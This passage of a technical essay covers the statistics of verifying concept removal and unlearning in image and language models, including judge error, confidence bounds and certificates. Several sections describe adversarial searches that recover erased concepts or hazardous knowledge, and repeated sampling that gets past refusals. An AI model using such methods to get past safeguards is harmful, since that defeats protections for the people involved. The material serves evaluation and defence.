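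*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the flag rate without estimating the judge's two error rates. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the tester subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its overall flag rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples this has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues point out that it becomes biased when the target is more common in the labelled sample than in the test, whereas Rogan–Gladen only requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both. This objection matters little in a removal test, because the tester can draw the labelled sample from the edited model's own outputs.

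When leaks are rare, however, human labels alone may be better than either correction. Suppose people label 200 more of the edited model's pictures and find Holm in 3, while the recogniser marks 41, including those 3. Prediction-powered inference gives $20.5\% - 38/200 = 1.5\%$, with a margin of about 6 points each way. The human labels alone also give 1.5%, with an interval from 0.3% to 4.3%. The recogniser makes so many mistakes that including it adds more noise than information. A tuned version, PPI++, would give it a weight of only about 6%. Lee and colleagues found that corrected judges do best against human labels when the true rate is near one half, and the rate after a successful removal should be far lower.

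The recogniser is more useful for deciding which pictures people should look at. If people inspect all 205 marked pictures and find Holm in 13, the leak rate is about 1.3%, with an interval from 0.7% to 2.2%. This interval is much narrower than the corrected one, and the inspection takes about as much human work as labelling 200 pictures at random. The estimate depends on the recogniser missing very few pictures of her and on people not mistaking lookalikes for her. A 5% false match rate in the human inspection would add about ten false identifications, nearly as many as the 13 they found.

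### What a single flag means

The fraction of flags that are right is the judge's *positive predictive value*. In the notation used here, the formula in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* is

$$P(\text{target} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\,\ell}{s\,\ell + m\,(1-\ell)}.$$

Suppose that 100 of the edited model's 10,000 outputs (1%) show Holm. The recogniser flags practically all of them. With a false match rate of 1%, it also flags 99 of the 9,900 outputs that show strangers, so about 50% of its flags are correct. With the 19.46% rate, it flags 1,927 of those outputs, and about 5% of its flags are correct.

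As removal improves, each remaining flag is less likely to be correct, because there are fewer true matches among the same number of false ones. The nudity tests by Farashah and colleagues seem to show this. On the P4D attack prompts, NudeNet flagged 59% of the unedited model's pictures and LlavaGuard, a second detector, flagged 21%. After the edit, they flagged 13% and 0.8%. If LlavaGuard was always correct, at most 35% of NudeNet's flags were right before the edit and at most 6% afterwards.

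In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers read 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and confirmed that 1,437 of them (22%) were. The paper prints this share as 78%, apparently because it swapped two percentages. Some of the answers came from an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the answer most likely to be harmful. Even a judge that wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless answers will almost certainly flag at least one in 10,000. The paper therefore multiplies each reported success rate by the share of flags that people confirmed. This corrects for false matches but doesn't account for harmful answers the judge missed, since nobody labelled the unflagged ones.

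Holm's lawyer would commit the *prosecutor's fallacy* by arguing that the recogniser marks only 1% of strangers, so a marked picture is 99% likely to show Holm. The prosecutor in a California robbery trial made a similar argument, treating the supposed rarity of couples who fitted the witnesses' description as the probability that the defendants were innocent. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

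Although 95% of flags are wrong, the company would be making the opposite mistake if it dismissed them all. A flag raises the probability that a picture shows Holm from 1% to 5%, which is a good reason to look at the picture.

The reverse of the prosecutor's fallacy is to treat an unmarked picture as proof that Holm is absent. Suppose the company raises the threshold to 0.383, where the false match rate is 1% but the recogniser catches only 37% of half-erased likenesses. If 1% of outputs are such likenesses, every 10,000 outputs contain 100 of them, and the recogniser misses 63. Yet 99.4% of unmarked pictures do not show Holm, mostly because 99% of all the pictures do not show her.

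### What a passed test means

The same arithmetic applies to removal claims as a group. Suppose that 10% of claimed removals are real, and that a test passes 95% of the real ones and 40% of the failures. These are invented rates, but a test that uses only the target's name could plausibly pass many failures, given how often erased concepts return under other wording. Of 1,000 claims, 95 real removals and 360 failures pass:

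$$\frac{95}{95+360} \approx 21\%.$$

So a pass raises the probability that the removal is real from 10% to 21%, which means it is still probably not real. Failing the test is much more informative, since fewer than 1% of the claims that fail are real removals.

The chance that a pass reflects a real removal depends heavily on the share of claimed removals that are real, which nobody knows. If half were real, 70% of passes would be real removals. Making the test pass fewer failed removals is easier than raising the share of claims that are real. For a pass to mean a 90% chance of real removal when only 10% of claims are real, the test could pass no more than about 1.2% of failed removals. Raising the pass rate for real removals from 95% to 100% would barely help.

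Repeating a weak test adds little evidence if the same failed removals pass every time, as they will when the concept appears only in responses to prompts that the test never uses. A second test that misses different failures adds more. If the two tests' errors were independent, passing both would raise the probability that the removal worked from 21% to 39%.

A pass is weaker evidence when a company reports its results selectively. A company that tries five ineffective edits, each with an independent 40% chance of passing, has a 92% chance of getting at least one pass. Anyone judging the claim should therefore ask how many edits the company tested before this one.

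## Choosing the prompts and the number of outputs

Anyone who tests an edited model takes a sample of prompts and a sample of seeds. The leak rate depends on where the prompts come from. Suppose that 95% of requests for Vera Holm use her name, 4% misspell it or use another language, and 1% describe her without naming her. If the edited model draws her for none of the named requests, 1% of the misspelled or foreign ones and 20% of the descriptions (all invented rates), the leak rate over all requests is

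$$0.95 \times 0 + 0.04 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.20 = 0.24\%.$$

A tester who prompts only with the removed person's name would estimate the leak rate at zero, while one who uses only descriptions of her would estimate it at near 20%. Both estimates are correct for the prompts tested but wrong for the requests people actually make.

### Prompts that leave out the name

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) measured how much the wording of a prompt matters. It tested five removal methods on 206 concepts, generated 30 images per prompt, and used a classifier to look for the removed concept. Some prompts named the concept, and others used a synonym or one of ten descriptions written by ChatGPT, five short and five long. For "dog", one description began "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". The table gives the share of images in which the classifier still found the concept,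 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two of the methods.

| Prompts | Unedited model | After MACE | After Unified Concept Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, by name | 94.3% | 1.4% | 17.4% |
| Objects, by synonym | 59.1% | 9.5% | 19.9% |
| Objects, by long description | 76.8% | 29.5% | 26.2% |
| Celebrities, by name | 89.7% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Celebrities, by long description | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.3% |

For erasing objects, MACE looks far better than Unified Concept Editing on prompts that name the object and slightly worse on prompts that describe it at length. Anyone worried about descriptions would have chosen the wrong method from a test that used only names.

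In the celebrity rows, MACE's 2.4% on descriptions is weaker evidence of removal than it looks, because the unedited model seldom drew a recognisable celebrity from a description. MACE cut the rate for names by a factor of 33 but the rate for descriptions by a factor of only three. Some of the remaining 2.4% may be strangers whom the detector mistook for the celebrity. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is also old, and a newer model that follows long prompts more closely could probably draw Holm from a description more often.

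Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built their prompts by combining 79 everyday objects, in 11 categories such as vehicles and furniture, with sizes, colours and materials. This gave 64 prompts per object, or 5,056 in all, and they generated four images per prompt, for 20,224 images from each model. They then erased a whole category, such as "vehicle", and asked for its members, such as a car or a red car. The erasure method MACE leaked least in six of the 11 categories, yet its images still showed the erased category more than 80% of the time in seven of the 11 (the count in the results table; the paper's text gives six). For vehicles the share was 91.6%, compared with 95.7% before the edit.

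A developer who wants cars gone can reasonably be expected to erase "car" as well as "vehicle", because somebody can list the kinds of vehicle, but nobody can list every description of Holm. Extra words can also make an erased object reappear when the prompt names it. Saha and colleagues erased single objects and then asked for each one with an attribute and a second object, as in "a blue couch and a potted plant". The erased object still appeared in 24–33% of images, depending on the method, compared with 92% before the edit. A test of Holm's removal should therefore include long, cluttered requests as well as "a photo of Vera Holm".

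### Screening prompts and finding real ones

A low count on descriptions is weak evidence of removal if the unedited model did not produce the target from them either. To avoid this, Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, had GPT-4o write prompts that did not mention the concept and kept those that made the unedited model produce it. In one of their examples, a model edited with the removal method SPM to erase Van Gogh's style still produced that style when asked for a painting of a starry night.

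*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) sets a stricter rule, under which a prompt qualifies only if the unedited model shows the concept in all five trial images. The test uses 200 qualifying prompts per concept. After this screening, weak prompts can't explain a result with no leaks, but the leak rate no longer reflects ordinary requests. A description that made the unedited model draw Holm 40% of the time would have only a 1% chance of qualifying, compared with 92% if one appearance in five were enough. An edit aimed at her name may work worst on such descriptions.

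The language and script of the prompt matter too. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, used translated questions about fictitious authors. A Llama 3 model that had unlearned the answers in English passed the standard test of forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi script. Bilingual reviewers had approved 96.5% of a sample of the Hindi translations, so bad translation probably doesn't explain the failure. The study tested one removal method on invented facts, and the gap may be a different size for real people. Still, typing Holm's name in another alphabet takes very little effort. Lizzo and Heck recommend that developers report which ways of asking they tested.

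The company's own log of requests is the best source of prompts for testing the ordinary-use claim. The company could run a random sample of these requests through the unedited model and pick out those that produce Holm, which would reveal descriptions that no employee would have thought of. However, old logs will contain too few descriptions, because people who could get Holm by typing her name had no reason to describe her, and some of them will start after the edit. The company should therefore sample new requests as well, and report the leak rate separately for names, misspellings and descriptions so that readers can apply their own weights.

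### What zero hits shows

After choosing the prompts, the tester must decide how many images to generate. As with the coin, if $n$ independent images contain no leak, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate $\ell$ is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. It comes from taking logarithms of $(1-\ell)^n = 0.05$. For small $\ell$, $\ln(1-\ell)$ is close to $-\ell$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3.0$, so $n\ell \approx 3$. For 99% confidence, the bound is roughly $4.6/n$.

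If none of 1,000 images shows the target, the upper bound on the leak rate is 0.3%. If users then generate ten million images from similar prompts, up to 30,000 could show the target. Shi and colleagues reported scores of 0.00%, each from 150 images, so the leak rate could still be as high as 2%. Zhu counted leaks on 1,500 fresh images per model, and finding none would give an upper bound of 0.2%.

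To rule out a rate of one in a million, a tester needs about three million clean images. Wei and colleagues timed Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 2.5 seconds per image on one graphics card. At that speed, generating three million images would take one card 87 days, or a hundred cards less than a day. Judging the images is harder, because a recogniser with a 1% false match rate would flag about 30,000 images of strangers, and people would have to check them all.

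A test can support a removal claim even if a few outputs show the removed person. One confirmed likeness in 1,000 images raises the bound from 0.3% to 0.47%, and three raise it to 0.77%. If a company finds one picture of Holm, reporting it therefore weakens the company's claim only slightly, unless it had claimed that she would never appear.

All these bounds assume that the judge catches every leak. If it catches only a share $s$, the tester has bounded $s\,\ell$, and must divide by $s$ to get a bound on $\ell$:

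$$\ell \le \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{s}.$$

In Holm's case, the recogniser at its stricter threshold detects 96% of good likenesses but only 37% of half-erased ones. Zero hits in 1,000 images therefore give 95% upper bounds of 0.31% on the rate of good likenesses and 0.81% on the rate of half-erased ones. The recogniser's sensitivity is itself an estimate. If it found Holm in all 50 of 50 known pictures, the same arithmetic applied to misses gives a 95% lower bound of 94% on its sensitivity. Combining two 95% bounds in this way guarantees only 90% confidence overall, because either could be wrong.

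At a false match rate of 1%, the chance of no flags in 1,000 images is about 1 in 23,000. Such a result suggests that the edited model draws unusual faces or no faces, or that the recogniser isn't working. The relevant count is the number of likenesses left after people have checked the flags, and $s$ must then account for the leaks that those people miss.

### When the images are not independent

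The assumption of independence matters in Tok's audit of Arc2Face. With the least similar stand-ins, the judge found none of the 30 removed people in 710 pictures. Treating the pictures as independent gives an upper bound of 0.42%. But each person contributed about 24 pictures, all from one trained adapter, so if the removal fails for somebody, it will probably fail in many of that person's pictures.

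Counting people instead of pictures gives zero failures out of 30 and an upper bound of 9.5%. This bounds the share of people who would have at least one match in a test like this one, whereas the 0.42% bounds the share of pictures that show the removed person. Someone deciding whether to trust the method with a new person needs the bound on people, since the removal could work for 19 people in 20 and fail badly for the twentieth. Neither figure describes people in general, because Tok chose the 30 for being unusually easy to confuse with others.

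The third quantity, which matters to each of the 30 people, is how often the model draws that particular person. If a person appears in none of their 24 pictures, they can conclude from those pictures alone only that the model draws them less than about 12% of the time.

To get a sound bound on the share of pictures, the tester has to allow for the resemblance between pictures of one person. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single result (match or no match), $m$ the number of pictures per person, and $\rho$ the correlation between two results for the same person. The number of matches among that person's pictures has the variance

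$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\,\sigma^2,$$

whereas independent pictures would give only $m\sigma^2$. The ratio of the two is the *design effect*,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

The effective sample size is the number of pictures divided by the design effect. With $m = 24$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 12.5, so Tok's 710 pictures are about as informative as 57 independent ones.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Design effect | 710 pictures are worth | 95% upper bound |
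|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 710 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 215 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 57 | 5.1% |

At $\rho = 1$, all of a person's pictures give the same result, so the effective sample size is the number of people. Using the effective sample size in the zero-hit formula is an approximation, but it is much more accurate than ignoring the clustering.

Nobody can estimate $\rho$ from a test with no hits, because every result is the same, so the tester has to take it from a similar test that did find leaks. Tok's middle policy is a good source, since all its matches came from two of the 30 people. If those two leaked equally, $\rho$ is about 0.36, and it is higher if they did not, so 0.5 is a reasonable value for this audit.

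The company's test of Holm has the same structure, with 30 prompts and ten images from each. At $\rho = 0.5$, its 300 images give only as much information as about 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 5.3%. Generating more images from the same prompts would hardly help. As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of prompts divided by $\rho$, which is 60 here, so even a million images could not bring the bound below 4.9%. Generating the same number of images from 300 different prompts, one from each, would bring the bound back to 1%, provided the prompts are really different. Images from 300 variations on "Vera Holm at a desk", all written by one employee, will tend to succeed or fail together.

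Generating several images per prompt helps to find prompts that leak only occasionally and to measure how often a given prompt leaks, but it is a poor way to learn about prompts in general. Wei and colleagues' averages cover 79 objects, so they are reasonably reliable, but each object has only five long descriptions, with 30 images each. If none of an object's 150 images showed a leak, the upper bound on the leak rate would be 2% if the images were independent. Because only five descriptions were tried, the same result would also be consistent with leaks from up to 45% of such descriptions.

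### Sampling text more than once

Repeating a test of a language model adds nothing under greedy decoding, because the answer never changes. Suppose a model gives Holm's home address in 1% of sampled answers. Its greedy answer may be a polite refusal every time, yet somebody who asks 128 times has a 72% chance of getting the address, since

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{128} = 0.72.$$

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) applied upper confidence bounds to this problem in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. They tested a Llama 2 model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. They sampled 1,024 answers per question and used 99% confidence bounds, so a question with no leaks would get a bound of 0.45%. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten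 the material, but for 38% of the questions the bound on the leak rate was above 10%. With 1,024 answers, a bound that high requires about 80 leaks, so small samples can't explain the result. Some of these leaks may be lucky guesses or wrong answers that contain the keyword, since a keyword search counts both.

Scholten and colleagues also give a bound for judges that return a score between 0 and 1, such as word overlap. It limits the probability of exceeding any score $x$:

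$$P(\text{score} > x) \le (\text{share of answers above } x) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.01 for 99% confidence. With 1,024 answers the square root is 4.7%, so even a perfectly clean result gives a bound ten times as high as the 0.45% for a yes-or-no judge. This is the price of a guarantee that holds for every value of $x$ at once. A tester who decides in advance what score counts as a leak can use the tighter bound.

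*Leak@k* measures what a persistent user would see. For a yes-or-no judge, the measure is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers leaks, averaged over the questions. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a question leak, the estimate for that question is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain a leak. With two leaks in 200 answers and $k = 10$, it is 9.8%.

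The main experiment used 400 questions about 20 fictitious authors from TOFU, with 200 sampled answers per question. A second language model checked whether each sampled answer implied the correct answer.

| Model | $k=1$ | $k=16$ | $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the authors | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| Retrained without the authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
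| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

NPO, a widely used unlearning method, leaks on 74.5% of the questions after 128 tries. *Leak@k* presents the rise in leakage with more tries as evidence that unlearned models have not really forgotten. But the retrained model, which never saw these authors, reaches 62.2%. It must be guessing, or the judge must be accepting wrong answers, and 128 tries give many chances for both. Only NPO's excess over the retrained model suggests leftover knowledge, and that excess is 3.7 percentage points at $k=1$ and 12.3 at $k=128$. The difference is real, but much smaller than NPO's raw score. RULE-GradDiff, the paper's own method, falls far below the retrained model, which is strong suppression but counts against a never-learned claim.

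The average leak rate can hide the effect of sampling. The NPO model leaked on 19% of the questions with greedy decoding, and 20.5% of its answers leaked with sampling. However, under sampling, the questions that had not leaked with greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of answers, and the questions that had leaked did so in only 62.4%.

Sampling settings matter as much as the number of answers. Most language-model software has a setting called *top-p*, which limits each choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. In the TOFU tests, leaks increased sharply with more tries at $p = 1$ but hardly increased at $p = 0.2$, even at a high temperature, which spreads the model's choices more evenly. A low $p$ excludes unlikely tokens, much as greedy decoding does, so testers should use the settings that real users have, or the least restrictive ones users can choose.

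Even 200 answers to a single question are a small sample. If none of them leaks, the estimated chance of a leak in the next $k$ answers is zero for every $k$, but the upper bound on that chance is $1 - 0.05^{k/200}$, which is 85% for $k = 128$. A clean result over hundreds of questions is much stronger evidence about the average leak rate, but someone worried about one home address needs thousands of answers to questions that ask for it, in several wordings. Scholten and colleagues point out that their bounds apply to fixed prompts, so a thousand clean answers to "Where does Vera Holm live?" don't limit how often the model would leak her address when asked which street she lives on.

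## Searching for inputs that bring the target back

A test on sampled prompts estimates how often the target appears when people write prompts like those in the sample. Someone determined to get pictures of Vera Holm will instead try one wording after another, keeping whatever comes closest, until the model draws her. Testers imitate this person with search methods, mostly automated, and report the attack success rate.

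Prompts found by search can bring the target back much more often than ordinary prompts do. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tested both kinds on an image model. Before editing, the model reproduced the target about 95% of the time with either kind. After editing with Erased Stable Diffusion, the rate was 26.5% with ordinary prompts and 66.7% with prompts found by search. With Unified Concept Editing, the rates were 18.5% and 36.9%. With Receler, which trains the model to resist such attacks, the rate was about 15% for both kinds, though it might be higher under a search unlike those used in training.

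### Why the rate is a lower limit

Suppose a search tries 1,000 prompts and 20 of them make the edited model draw Holm. This shows that the model can still produce her. If none of the 1,000 works, a prompt that nobody tried might still work. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the worst behaviour a test finds in a language model is only a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour, because nobody can try every input.

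How much a failed search counts in favour of removal depends on how good the search is. The company could measure this by aiming the same search at ten presenters whom the model still draws, with their names forbidden. If the search finds nine of them, a failure to find Holm is about ten times as likely if she is gone as if she is still there and equally easy to find. If it finds only three, the ratio is about 1.4, and the failed search is hardly evidence at all. (These numbers are illustrative.)

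Even a successful search can mislead, because a search for high recogniser scores will find both pictures of Holm and pictures that the recogniser mistakes for Holm. Zhu guards against this by requiring two unrelated detectors to agree that the concept has returned. The tester should also rerun each successful prompt with new seeds, since the best of 10,000 pictures may have scored well by chance.

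The input itself may also supply what the model had lost. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, discuss a search on a language model that had unlearned hazardous biology. The search found a 100-token string that raised the model's accuracy to nearly 55% on a test of just under 1,300 multiple-choice questions. They estimate that this many correct answers amount to about 1,430 bits of information and that the string could hold about 1,500, so it might have contained the answers. But the search had used fewer than ten of the questions, so the string seems unlikely to have picked up the answers to the rest.

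Their experiment is more persuasive. They trained a small model on the test, searched for a string that helped this model, and then gave the string to the original model, which had never unlearned anything. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. A string found this way can therefore raise a score by about 14 points when there is no unlearned knowledge to recover, so a similar rise in an unlearned model does not prove that the knowledge survived.

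Image models raise the same problem. A long search for Holm could produce a description of her face so exact that any good image model would draw a fair likeness from it. To rule this out, the tester should run the same search with the same budget on a reference model and compare the success rates.

### Success and search budget

*Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that "attack success rate" usually means the share of goals that the attacker reached, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeeded. A goal might be "get a picture of Holm at her desk". Some testers allow one attempt per goal, while others allow hundreds and count a success if any attempt works. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, 392 attempts produce at least one success 98% of the time.

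That example comes from a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 outputs per goal and its rival scored 31% with one. In the same paper, simply repeating 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, without disguising them, got at least one compliant answer to 83% of them from a Llama 2 model. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although that study used a different judge.

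Mansi and colleagues measured how the query budget affects concept removal. They took three copies of SD-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, that had been edited to remove sexual content. They attacked each copy with three search methods, using budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries and five random seeds per budget.

| Removal method | Success rate, 100 queries | Success rate, 10,000 queries | Top of the range across seeds, 10,000 queries |
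|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0% | 65% | 80% |
| TraSCE | 0% | 60% | 80% |

A tester who stopped at 100 queries would have reported three perfect removals. None of the curves had levelled off by 10,000 queries, and Mansi and colleagues conclude that a success rate at one budget can't support a claim about a larger one.

The conclusion is right, but the rise is less surprising than it looks. Their formula defines the rate as the share of prompts that succeed, which should be about the same for 100 prompts as for 10,000 if prompt quality is constant. A rise from 0% to 65% suggests either that the search improved as it went on or that the rate is the share of searches with at least one success. In the second case, a constant chance of 1 in 10,000 per query would give rates of about 1%, 10% and 63% at the three budgets. With enough queries,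 the rate would approach 100% for any model with a nonzero chance per query.

The same arithmetic applies to false matches. A detector that wrongly marks one picture in 10,000 would produce the same curve on a model that had completely lost the concept. The large gap between Erased Stable Diffusion and the other two methods is probably real, unless the detector made many more mistakes on some models than on others. Without a reference model, it is less clear how much of each curve reflects the removed concept. Mansi and colleagues also note that the results varied more between seeds at larger budgets, but this is expected because the near-zero rates at small budgets have little room to vary.

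A tester can sometimes forecast what a larger budget would find. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each query the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Let $p(n)$ be the value that only one query in $n$ exceeds. They found that for the most dangerous queries

$$-\log(-\log p(n))$$

rises in roughly a straight line with $\log n$. This means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks $\log p(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in ten leaks once in $10^6$ answers and the worst in 100 leaks once in $10^4$. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. It should fall to about 2.7 for the worst query in 1,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 10,000, which would leak about once in 60 answers.

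Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, so they do not apply to someone who learns from each failed query. They are also much easier to make for text, because a language model gives the probability of a particular answer directly. Measuring a probability of one in a million in an image model would require generating millions of pictures.

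### A certificate for a neighbourhood of prompts

Mansi and colleagues propose what they call a certificate, an upper bound on the probability that the model produces the target when its input is a random point near a prompt about the target. The bound doesn't depend on how long anybody searched.

To define "near", they work with the embeddings that the text encoder makes from prompts. They train a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to tell the embeddings of prompts about the target from those of neutral captions. The classifier's weights give a direction $d$ along which the target becomes stronger or weaker. The neighbourhood of a prompt with embedding $x$ consists of the points within a distance $r$ along this direction:

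$$\{x + s\,d : |s| \le r\}.$$

Each target has 600 test prompts, so the whole neighbourhood consists of 600 short lines. The program picks many random points on each line.

Another classifier, the embedding classifier, then checks whether each moved embedding still represents the target. If it doesn't, the attempt is a *steering failure* and the model generates nothing. If it does, the edited model generates a picture from the embedding, and a pixel classifier checks whether the picture shows the target.

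Let $a$ be the probability of a steering failure, and $b$ the probability that a picture shows the target when steering succeeds. The overall probability of a leak is

$$P(\text{leak}) = a\,P(\text{leak} \mid \text{failure}) + (1-a)\,b \le a + b.$$

The inequality sets two unknown or awkward factors to 1, their largest possible value. The bound therefore counts every steering failure as a leak, even though an embedding that has lost the target seems less likely to produce it.

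The classifiers make mistakes, so the measured shares may differ from $a$ and $b$. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time can shift a share by at most five percentage points, because each mistake changes a count by one. The certificate adds both error rates to the bound.

The last step allows for chance. If $\hat\mu$ is the average of $n$ independent measurements between 0 and 1, and $\mu$ is the true mean, *Hoeffding's inequality* says that

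$$P(\mu \ge \hat\mu + \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The true mean is therefore unlikely to lie more than a margin $\varepsilon$ above the observed average. To keep the risk of this below $\delta$, one sets the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solves for the sample size:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

### The bound on an unedited model

Mansi and colleagues illustrate the method with violent content on SDXL-Turbo, a larger image model, before removing anything from it. For the text measurements, they choose a margin of 0.005 and a risk of 0.001, which requires $6.908/0.00005 \approx 138{,}156$ samples. Images take longer to generate, so they accept a margin of 0.015 and a risk of 0.004, which requires $5.521/0.00045 \approx 12{,}270$ samples.

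| Quantity | Measured value | Margin | Risk | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering failures | 0.268 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 138,156 |
| Error rate of the embedding classifier | 0.134 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 138,156 |
| Pictures marked as violent | 0.158 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 12,270 |
| Error rate of the pixel classifier | 0.137 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 12,270 |
| Sum | 0.697 | 0.040 | 0.010 | |

The measured values and margins add up to 0.737. The chance that at least one of the four estimates is off by more than its margin is at most 1%, the sum of the individual risks. So with 99% confidence, the model produces violent content from at most 73.7% of the random points.

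Only 15.8 of those 73.7 percentage points come from pictures that the classifier marked. Steering failures, which produced no pictures, contribute 26.8 points, and classifier errors contribute another 27.1.

### Bounds and attacks on six removal methods

In the main experiment, Mansi and colleagues applied six removal methods to two image models and three categories of target (ten artistic styles, three kinds of unsafe content and ten celebrities), giving 36 combinations of method, model and category. For each combination, they compared the average bound with the average success rate of each search method. The bound was higher than all of these rates in 32 combinations. The table shows the results for celebrities on SD-Turbo.

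| Removal method | Lowest and highest attack success rates | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 0.000–0.069 | 0.105 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 0.101–0.400 | 0.552 |
| MACE | 0.083–0.150 | 0.536 |
| SSD | 0.074–0.133 | 0.652 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.011–0.034 | 0.053 |
| CoGFD | 0.047–0.086 | 0.095 |

The widest gap in the study is for SSD, a method that weakens the weights most important to the target. Mansi and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that attacks can seriously underestimate the remaining leakage, especially for identities. But the bound of 0.652 for SSD would hold whether the true leak rate were 60% or 6%. A high bound means only that the test could not rule out a high leak rate.

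Classifier error alone can produce a large bound. On SD-Turbo, the two classifiers had mean accuracies of 94.2% and 93.1%. Their errors add 12.7 percentage points and the margins add 4, so with classifiers of average accuracy, a model that never drew the target would still get a bound of about 17%. If both classifiers were 80% accurate, it would get at least 44%. A company could therefore lower its bound considerably by training better classifiers, without changing the image model.

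Some of the lowest bounds are therefore puzzling. Six of the 36 are below the minimum that average classifiers would allow, including the 0.053 for Unified Concept Editing in the table. Subtracting the margins from 0.053 leaves 0.013 for both classifiers' errors, all steering failures and all marked pictures. The classifiers for those celebrities would have to be far more accurate than average.

The pixel classifier may also have learned to recognise portraits in general rather than the celebrity. Its training compared pictures from prompts about a celebrity with pictures from neutral web captions, and a classifier can separate those two sets well by recognising portraits. It would then mark portraits of strangers as leaks, which might help explain the high bounds for celebrities. The low bounds for Unified Concept Editing and CoGFD count against this as a full explanation, unless those edits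 also stopped the model from drawing portraits. In a test for Holm, the classifier's training pictures should therefore include other women who fit her description.

### An average over a chosen neighbourhood

Mansi and colleagues' definition takes an average over random points in the concept neighbourhood, although they write that their bound "holds uniformly" over it, which sounds as if it covers every point. As with the ordinary-use claim, a low average can hide a few inputs that bring Holm back every time, and those are the inputs a searcher looks for.

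Researchers who study image classifiers have names for the two quantities. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish adversarial robustness, which concerns whether any permitted change to an input causes an error, from probabilistic robustness, which concerns how often random changes do. Probabilistic robustness depends on the distribution from which the changes are drawn, and a poor choice can understate the risk. They therefore search a permitted set of distributions for the one that gives the worst average. If the set includes every possible distribution, this worst average equals the adversarial result, because a distribution can put all its weight on the worst input.

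In image models, the choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of removal method. Zhu tested Safe Latent Diffusion, set to suppress nudity, on two sets of prompts. The detector flagged nudity in 14.1% of the pictures from a standard benchmark of mostly indirect prompts, but in 85.5% of those from explicit prompts. We could infer little about the second set from a bound computed on the first.

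The neighbourhoods in the certificate are also narrow. Each is a line in a space with 2,048 dimensions for the larger model, and some points on it may not correspond to any prompt a user could type. For celebrities, a language model produced the prompts by rewording "An image of" followed by the person's name. A certificate for Holm built this way would probably miss descriptions of her programme and studio, just as the company's first test did.

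In four of the 36 combinations, an attack scored above the bound. Three of these involved MACE. When MACE had removed unsafe content from SD-Turbo, all three attacks exceeded the bound of 0.219, with success rates of 0.228 to 0.250. Mansi and colleagues found that successful prompts from such cases hardly made sense as language. They suggest that a direction learned from ordinary prompts misses these inputs, and that training the classifier on such inputs might help. They also note that the averages for unsafe content cover only three concepts, so one unusual concept can shift them.

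The explanation is plausible, and the four cases do not disprove the certificate, because prompts selected for success can easily do better than the average point. But they do show that the certificate is not an upper limit on what a searcher can achieve. Mansi and colleagues add that such prompts are unrealistic in practice. That is a fair defence of an ordinary-use claim, since few people type gibberish by accident, but not of a search claim, because an attacker has no reason to care whether a prompt is readable.

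### 138,156 samples from 600 prompts

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent measurements, but the 138,156 text samples came from only 600 prompts per target, about 230 from each (the worked example mentions 714 prompts). Mansi and colleagues reply that samples sharing a prompt are still independent, because each sample uses a fresh random distance along the line and each picture uses fresh noise.

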